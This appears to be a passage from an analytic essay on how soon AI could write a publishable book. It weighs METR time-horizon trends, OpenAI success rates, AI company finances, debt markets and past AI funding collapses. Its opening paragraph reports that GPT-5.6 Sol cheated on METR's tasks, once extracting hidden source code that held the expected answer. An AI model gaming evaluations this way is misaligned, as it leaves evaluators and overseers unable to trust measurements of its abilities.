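Cheating also made the horizon hard to measure when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated such attempts, and METR did not consider any of these values reliable. A 1,000-hour book would take six and a half more doublings from the low estimate and fewer than two from the high one.

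Kinniment and colleagues updated the measurements in November with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, says some abilities were still growing exponentially but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Planning or editing a serious non-fiction book takes a lot of judgement, so the exponential trend in software may be a poor guide to how quickly models will improve at it.

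### Software tests and real work

Rein gave several reasons for testing software skills: METR worries most about the dangers of AI in software fields, AI developers concentrate on them, and programs can mark the work.

His interviewer, Daniel Filan, questioned whether time is a good measure of difficulty. Someone who can solve a certain kind of differential equation may do it as quickly as someone else multiplies two-digit numbers by hand, yet the equation seems harder. Rein answered that METR tries to leave expertise out of the measure, since models already have a lot of knowledge and still fail at simple tasks. But publishers pay largely for expertise and talent when they buy a book, and time doesn't measure these, since a good novelist and a bad one can both spend 1,000 hours on a manuscript.

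METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though they start from different levels, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Nobody has published a horizon for novels, but if the one for prose were a hundredth of the one for software, the book would need another 6.6 doublings, or just over two years at four months each.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points to differences that METR itself listed between its tasks and real ones. Programs mark all the tasks, which leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgements. Few of the tasks punish a single mistake, and none requires working with other agents. Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers, because models now complete long programming tasks that earlier ones couldn't.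 But his objection is strong against using the trend to predict when a model could write a novel.

From what OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI, Naam calculates that models succeed 80 percent of the time on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous instructions, impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates that convert ECI scores into METR horizons are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Starting from 16 minutes, a 1,000-hour task is almost twelve doublings away. At four months per doubling, that would take four years, but Naam argues that real-world horizons are growing more slowly.

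OpenAI's own numbers give a more mixed picture. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, its agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13 to 35 percent. METR's formula, fitted to these two points for each month, gives rough horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
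| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80 percent horizon barely changed. The 80 percent figures are less certain because they lie far below the task lengths in the data. If the pattern is real, models are getting better at difficult tasks faster than they are becoming reliable on easy ones. If the 50 percent horizon kept doubling every five months, it would reach 1,000 hours in mid-2030.

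Success rates also varied by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own at 79 percent of tasks monitoring training runs, but at only 25 percent of tasks writing the code that runs its finished models. Researchers may hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

METR had published many of the same warnings before Naam wrote. The people it times resemble new hires or freelance contractors, who lack the background of regular staff, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. If an author does in 1,000 hours what METR's people would do in 10,000, the book is another 3.3 doublings away. METR also found that agents did much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. It doesn't report a 99 percent horizon, because that would take many more tasks, all very short. It expects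 horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend to those at 50 and 80 percent, but OpenAI's figures are a reason to doubt this.

### Turning years into releases

OpenAI took 29 months to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and 13 months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, so two years covers one or two numbered generations. At the recent rate of new ECI records, two years would also bring about 14 record-setting models, or 18 if same-day releases are counted separately. Forecasts of "two releases" and "fifteen releases" may therefore refer to the same date, because they count different kinds of release.

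A record may not bring a book any closer, because mathematics and software scores don't measure prose, and a model can lead on one without leading on the other. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when Astra took the overall lead, it set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 on software, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

Counting public releases also misses progress inside companies. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released when METR's review of the company appeared in November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic's next release could include several months of improvement.

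The fourth premise is already true if we count releases. OpenAI took three (GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) to get from GPT-2's coherent paragraphs to passable essays. Far more than three leading models have come out since, and no one has shown that any of them can write a publishable book unaided. The difference is much smaller in years. GPT-4 came out four years after GPT-2, and METR's trends would put such a book four and a half to eight years after GPT-4, or later if models improve more slowly at prose than at software.

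## What slower visible progress would do to funding

If METR's software trends held for prose, a publishable book would be roughly one to four years away, and developers would have to fund the models in between from sales and investors' money. When a better model brings in customers, the rising sales lead investors to expect more and fund the next model. If customers notice no improvement, they stop increasing their spending, investors lower their expectations, and the developer has less to spend on a model that might have been noticeably better.

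Anthropic's sales in 2026 give some idea of how strongly customers respond to slower visible progress. Revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third, so quarterly growth fell from about 150 percent to 45 percent. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributes this partly to the models, saying that users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and that OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He also mentions a possible seasonal dip. Yet by METR's measure, Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast in this period as they had before October 2025. The programmer who writes techtrenches.dev reports avoiding the newest Claude model for most of the year because older ones followed instructions better. One quarter is weak evidence, but it suggests that sales depend more on what customers notice, and on how a model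 compares with its rivals, than on test scores.

### What the next models would cost

Suppose a model costs 1 unit and each successor costs three times as much as the one before. Two more models cost 3 + 9 = 12 units, and four more cost 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120. Doubling the number of additional models multiplies their total cost by ten. If costs stay flat at 1 unit per model, four more models cost 4 units.

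Rising costs also make a single disappointment more dangerous. Suppose each model costs three times as much as the last and earns one and a half times its own cost. The first costs 1 unit and earns 1.5, so the developer needs another 1.5 from investors to build the second, which costs 3. The second earns 4.5, and investors have to add 4.5 to build the third, which costs 9. Every model makes a profit, but the developer needs three times as much outside money each time. Now suppose customers see little difference in the second model and it earns only 2. The developer then needs 7 for the third, from investors who have just seen it lose 1 on the second. If costs had stayed flat, the developer could have paid for the second model out of the first one's sales, without investors.

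Which case applies depends on whether one counts costs per release or per year. Most of the 2026 Claude models took less than five times GPT-4's estimated training compute, so the cost of a single release has not grown enormously. But Anthropic's total computing bill rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Only 27 percent of the 2026 figure went on serving paying customers (Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?*). The other $6.5 billion, which went on training, research, free users and other uses, was at least 2.8 times the amount spent on them a year earlier, since the entire bill was then $2.33 billion.

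If a developer makes six releases a year and its spending grows 2.8-fold annually, it spends about 19 percent more on each release than on the last. The next four releases together then cost about 6 times as much as the last one, which is close to the flat case, while the next four years cost about 94 times as much as the last year. The wait for a book lasts years, so investors face something like the expensive case for as long as developers keep nearly tripling their research budgets.

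### Earlier collapses in AI funding

Funders have given up on AI before. In 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed a computer translating more than sixty Russian sentences into English using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Enthusiasts expected the rest of the problem to take three to five years. American government agencies had spent about $20 million on machine translation by 1966, when an expert committee called ALPAC found that the machines were slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, who were not in short supply. The agencies stopped nearly all of the funding, and American research on the subject hardly recovered for a decade. The episode fits the argument about the essay and the book because the remaining work turned out to be far harder than the demonstration.

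Britain followed in 1973. The Science Research Council had asked the mathematician James Lighthill to survey the field, and he concluded that it had not delivered the major impact researchers had promised. One of his reasons was the combinatorial explosion. A program that searches through possibilities may do well on a toy problem and fail on a real one, because the possibilities multiply at every step. With ten choices per step, there are a thousand ways to take three steps and a trillion ways to take twelve. The council stopped funding AI at all but a few universities. Large-scale funding returned only in 1983, with the Alvey programme, which put £350 million into British computing research, including AI.

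Expert systems, which applied rules that programmers had collected from specialists, did have paying customers. One called XCON checked orders for the computer maker DEC and saved it tens of millions of dollars. By 1985 companies around the world were spending over a billion dollars a year on AI, some of it on special computers called Lisp machines. Two years later, ordinary workstations could do the same work for less, and the market for Lisp machines, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed. The expert systems were also expensive to keep up to date and failed on cases that no rule covered.

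Each time, early successes didn't extend to harder work as quickly as researchers had led funders to expect, and that could happen again. The biggest difference now is revenue. Machine translation in 1966 and British AI in 1973 each depended on a few public bodies, so one critical report could end most of their income. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports from the company's prospectus that Anthropic took in that amount in six months. The money comes from nearly 12,000 organisations that each spend at least $100,000 a year, along with many smaller customers, so no committee could end all of it.

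Lisp machine makers had revenue, though, and still failed because their customers found something cheaper that did the same work. An AI developer whose models stop improving faces the same risk, because competitors get time to catch up and sell much the same thing for less. Amazon, for example, has just introduced Ergo, a model whose weights (its internal numbers) are open, so others can run it themselves.

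### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and spend

Newspapers often quote a company's run rate, or annualised revenue, which is its revenue from a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year. For a fast-growing company, this is far more than it has actually earned. Anthropic's run rate based on the third quarter of 2026 was $67 billion, but its revenue for the first nine months of that year was about $33 billion.

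Anthropic's half-year figures come from the prospectus it filed with the American market regulator on 26 October. OpenAI has filed nothing comparable. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites OpenAI's 2025 accounts. These are audited, but they reached the public through the writer Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times then verified them. OpenAI's 2026 figures come from press reports and the company's own forecasts.

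| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | $4.6 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Revenue in 2026 | $16.3 billion in the first half, $16.8 billion in the third quarter | $35 billion expected for the year |
| Operating result | Loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026 | Loss of $20.92 billion in 2025, and about $13.5 billion in one quarter of 2026 |
| Cash flow | $3.9 billion coming in, first half of 2026 | Up to $45 billion going out, 2026 |

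Accounting charges on loans that investors could swap for shares made up $72.4 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion headline loss for the half-year. If someone lends $100 on those terms and the shares they could claim rise in value to $300, the company has to record a $200 loss, even though it has paid out no money. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion of it. In the April to June quarter, it made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion.

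OpenAI's position is much weaker. The Information reported that the company may use up to $45 billion in cash this year, about 80 percent more than earlier forecasts, according to Világgazdaság. OpenAI raised $122 billion earlier in 2026, and in September it sought another $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It has since lowered these targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion because investors showed limited interest, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*, which relies on the Financial Times and mostly on unnamed backers and advisers.

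OpenAI answered that its annualised revenue had risen by 70 percent in the third quarter. Axios, citing unnamed sources, had put it near $70 billion at the end of September. At that rate, OpenAI would bring in $17.5 billion in the last quarter, half of what it expects for all of 2026, so revenue must have been much lower for most of the year. The company forecasts $105 billion for 2027, three times this year's expected revenue. That follows a 2.7-fold increase from 2025 to 2026, so OpenAI is planning for growth to speed up slightly as it gets larger.

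Hardly any of this funding depends on literature. Businesses mainly pay Anthropic for help with software and office work, so investors can be satisfied for years even if no model writes a good novel. A developer also loses little revenue if its models' prose stays bad, which may be one reason such a novel is taking so long.

### Promises to buy computing

Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it does now. *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026) reports $518 billion of computing commitments that the company largely cannot cancel. A wider count by The New York Times, cited in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, reaches $807 billion over the coming decade, including conditional agreements that may end up costing less. Developers have to book this capacity years ahead, before they know how much their customers will use.

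Spread evenly over ten years, $807 billion is about $81 billion a year. Anthropic spent 55 percent of its revenue on computing in the first half of 2026. To keep to that share, it would need to average $147 billion of revenue a year, about 2.2 times its third-quarter run rate. That may be quite achievable for a company that has just grown fourteenfold in a year. But if revenue stayed at its third-quarter rate, an $81 billion annual bill would exceed it, and Anthropic would still have to pay for most of the computing. The company also warns in its prospectus that its growth rate could decline, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026).

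The companies that build data centres have made even bigger bets. After the first quarter, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77 percent from $410 billion the year before, according to a count in Tom's Hardware. Despite large profits from search, shopping and advertising, even these companies are borrowing more. Reuters' *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth* reports that more than $500 billion of AI-related debt has been issued so far this year. The largest cloud companies issued $279 billion of it, over two and a half times their total for all of 2025.

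Debt matters to the argument because a company has to repay lenders but not shareholders. Unhappy shareholders can sell their shares to someone else, and the company keeps the money it raised. A loan comes due on a fixed date, whether or not the models have improved by then. A company that can't repay it needs a new loan, at whatever interest rate lenders are charging at the time.

### What lenders charge for AI debt

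That price has gone up sharply for the weaker borrowers. Investors measure it by the spread, which is the extra yield on a company's bond over a safe benchmark, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). They can also buy credit default swaps, which insure against a borrower failing to pay. *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* (Dimauro, 2026) reported that demand for this insurance had already pushed up prices by mid-October. The table combines Reuters' figures for spreads with late-November insurance prices from *KI-Schulden* (2026), a German market analysis.

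| Borrower | Rise in spread over three months (basis points) | Cost of insuring $10 million of debt for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 15 | $94,000 (Alphabet only) |
| Data-centre projects | 118 | |
| Oracle | 178 | $356,000 |
| SoftBank | | $501,000 |
| CoreWeave | 557 | $1,314,000 |

CoreWeave owns data centres and rents out the computing. Its unsecured bonds now yield about 17.5 percent. An insurance price can also be turned into a rough chance of default:

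P = 1 − e^(−5s / (1 − R))

P is the chance of default within five years, s is the yearly premium as a share of the debt, and R is the share lenders expect to recover after a default. With a premium of 13.14 percent and the usual assumption that lenders recover 40 percent, CoreWeave's chance of default comes to 67 percent, close to the 68 percent that *KI-Schulden* cites. Alphabet's comes to about 7.5 percent. Both figures are probably too high as forecasts, because sellers of this insurance charge for taking the risk as well as for the losses they expect. So few people trade these contracts that a few deals can also move the price.

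CoreWeave isn't about to run out of money either. It says it can avoid further unsecured borrowing at these yields through 2027. It expects its next loan, secured by Nvidia chips, to cost 7 to 7.5 percent and cover over 90 percent of the spending it will fund. Lenders are still financing AI, but they want collateral or a borrower with profits from another business. Slower progress would hurt the debt-funded part of the industry first. A project with no tenant yet can repay its bonds only if somebody wants the computing when the building is ready.

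### The market fall in November

Share prices fell as well. By late November the Nasdaq 100, an index of large technology companies, was down 8 percent for the month, according to World Journal's *黃仁勳復職也沒用？*. CFi.CN's *AI可持续疑虑重创科技股 11月成18年最差* (2026) reports a fall of only 2.7 percent in the Nasdaq index for the full month, still the worst November in 18 years. Prices rallied at the end of the month, and the two reports may also use different Nasdaq indexes. Nvidia's 24.5 percent fall is clearer evidence of the decline. Nebius, which, like CoreWeave, rents out computing power, had lost 45 percent when World Journal's article appeared, while Amazon and Meta were roughly level.

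Technology shares around the world had become cheaper relative to expected profits than at any time since 2012. The ratio of share price to the profit per share that analysts forecast for the coming year had fallen below 13, about half its level in January. This suggests that many investors doubted the forecasts.

The fall in November suggests that funders don't judge AI mainly by visible gains. That month, Claude Fable 5.2 took the top score on Epoch AI's index by a wide margin, and on the 20th Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis made news around the world. Investors attributed the fall to borrowing costs, the American midterm elections and the stricter regulation that might follow, and doubts about whether the spending on data centres would ever pay off, rather than to disappointing models. Nvidia's chief executive also resigned and came back, but a strategist at the investment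 firm Man Group considered his departure less important than the elections and interest rates.

The fifth premise therefore needs changing. Investors can lose patience even while models are improving quickly, if profits arrive more slowly than interest payments come due or if safer investments pay more. Slower progress would give them one more reason to leave.

Investors didn't leave altogether in November. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on the 19th and raised $81 billion, the most in any initial public offering, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The shares, sold at $83, opened at $111.50 and briefly passed $115, but fell below $83 within days. Anyone who bought at the opening price had by then lost more than a quarter of their money, but the company still had the proceeds.

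### Whether sales could pay for a slow stretch

Anthropic could probably get through a slow period on its own income. In the first half of 2026, it spent about $2.4 billion on computing to serve its paying customers and earned $16.3 billion from them. Spending 11 percent less on its other computing would have eliminated its $693 million operating loss, if revenue had stayed the same. By the third quarter it no longer needed that cut. Mowshowitz, citing Bloomberg, gives an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent, though adjusted margins leave out some real costs.

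The weak point is the assumption that revenue stays the same. A developer that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, and Anthropic has already experienced some of this. According to techtrenches.dev, Amodei wrote that the company had probably lost much of a lead of several months by holding back the Mythos model from February to June. Growth slowed in the third quarter, immediately afterwards. If every developer slowed down together, customers would have no better model to switch to and the savings would be real, at least until makers of cheaper models caught up.

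Fixed commitments reduce the savings further. When a company has already promised to pay for its chips, postponing a training run saves money only if the chips can be used for something else. As long as customers want more of Claude than Anthropic can supply, it can earn money by using the idle chips to serve them. If demand had stalled too, it would be paying for unused chips. A company can therefore afford a slow stretch in training while its sales are growing, but much less easily if sales slow at the same time, as the argument about the book predicts.

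A small test came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next pretraining run from November to January. The company might extend the delay if its safety work isn't ready, but smaller research projects are continuing (IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*). Anthropic's shares rose by 15.86 percent that day, according to CFi.CN's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026). Világgazdaság suggests shareholders might approve because slower development could raise margins and let the company focus on earning more from its existing models.

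Other causes explain the rise at least as well. MSCI, a company that compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic at the close of trading that day, and funds that copy its indexes have to buy whatever it adds. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports that the shares had already gained about 11 percent on the Friday, before Amodei published anything. Several banks had just recommended the stock. Investors could also have known about the delay for a month, because the October prospectus listed it among the risks, according to techtrenches.dev. Joining an index doesn't always lift a share price, though. SpaceX fell nearly 7 percent on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100, according to Reuters' *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride*. At most, the rise shows that shareholders didn't treat a six-week delay as a serious loss, and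 nobody has tested how they would react to a delay of a year.

OpenAI has less money to fall back on. At a cash outflow of $45 billion a year, the $122 billion it raised earlier in 2026 would last about two years and eight months. If the outflow grew by 80 percent next year, the money would be nearly gone by the end of 2027. The company could cut research, raise prices or sell more advertising, and its 1.2 billion weekly users are valuable. But it regularly needs new funding, and in the autumn of 2026 it was struggling to raise it, even though Astra had been the best model in the world when it came out.

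### How less money would slow progress

If developers stopped raising their budgets, training compute would grow only as fast as chips improve. At the last decade's rate of chip improvement, compute would grow about 1.4-fold a year instead of fivefold. The table shows how long effective compute would take to grow a hundredfold, the increase that halves the reducible loss in the earlier example.

| Budgets | Growth in compute per year | Gain from better methods per year | Time for a hundredfold increase |
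|---|---|---|---|
| Keep growing | 5-fold | 3-fold | 20 months |
| Stay flat | 1.4-fold | 3-fold | 38 months |
| Stay flat | 1.4-fold | 1.6-fold | 68 months |

Flat budgets would roughly double the wait if researchers kept finding better methods at the same rate. That rate might fall, because many methods save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, and because researchers need chips for their experiments. In the last row, where it does fall, the wait more than triples. Progress slows a great deal in either case but doesn't stop, unlike machine translation research after 1966.

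A crash would also leave the data centres standing. New owners could buy them cheaply and charge less for computing, as happened with fibre-optic cable after the telecoms crash of 2001. But chips lose their value in a few years, while cable stays useful for decades, so the low prices wouldn't last as long.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI computing on LessWrong, argued in 2025 that investors cannot sustain the current growth in training compute beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Otherwise, he thought it would take until around 2050 to repeat this decade's growth. He expected individual developers to get 5-gigawatt training systems between 2029 and 2031, rather than in 2028 as the trend suggested. He also expected models to reach a 50 percent time horizon of one month between 2030 and 2032. In his forecast, scaling slows because developers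 run short of money, even if models hit no technical limit.

Ord expects progress to slow appreciably sooner, from 2027. He has argued that reinforcement learning brought quick gains partly because it started with so little compute, the same argument as for the first round of gains. A developer that uses 1 percent of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold with 9 percent more compute overall. Once reinforcement learning takes half of the total, the same tenfold increase requires five and a half times as much total compute.

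Nesov's dates for the time horizon already look too late. METR measured a time horizon of 16 hours for Mythos Preview in spring 2026, and a working month is about 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings more. Doublings have recently taken about four months, but each would have to take more than a year for models to reach a working month only in 2030. His point about money has held up better, since lenders became choosier in 2026, well before his deadline. However, few people in 2025 expected Anthropic's revenue to grow fourteenfold in a year, and his exception allows for growth like that.

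The timing matters for the book. If the length of task a model can complete doubles every four months, a model would reach a 1,000-hour task in 2028, before Nesov expects the money to run out but after Ord expects progress to slow. If doubling takes seven months, or if prose lags behind software, that would happen in 2030 or later, when both expect computing to grow more slowly.
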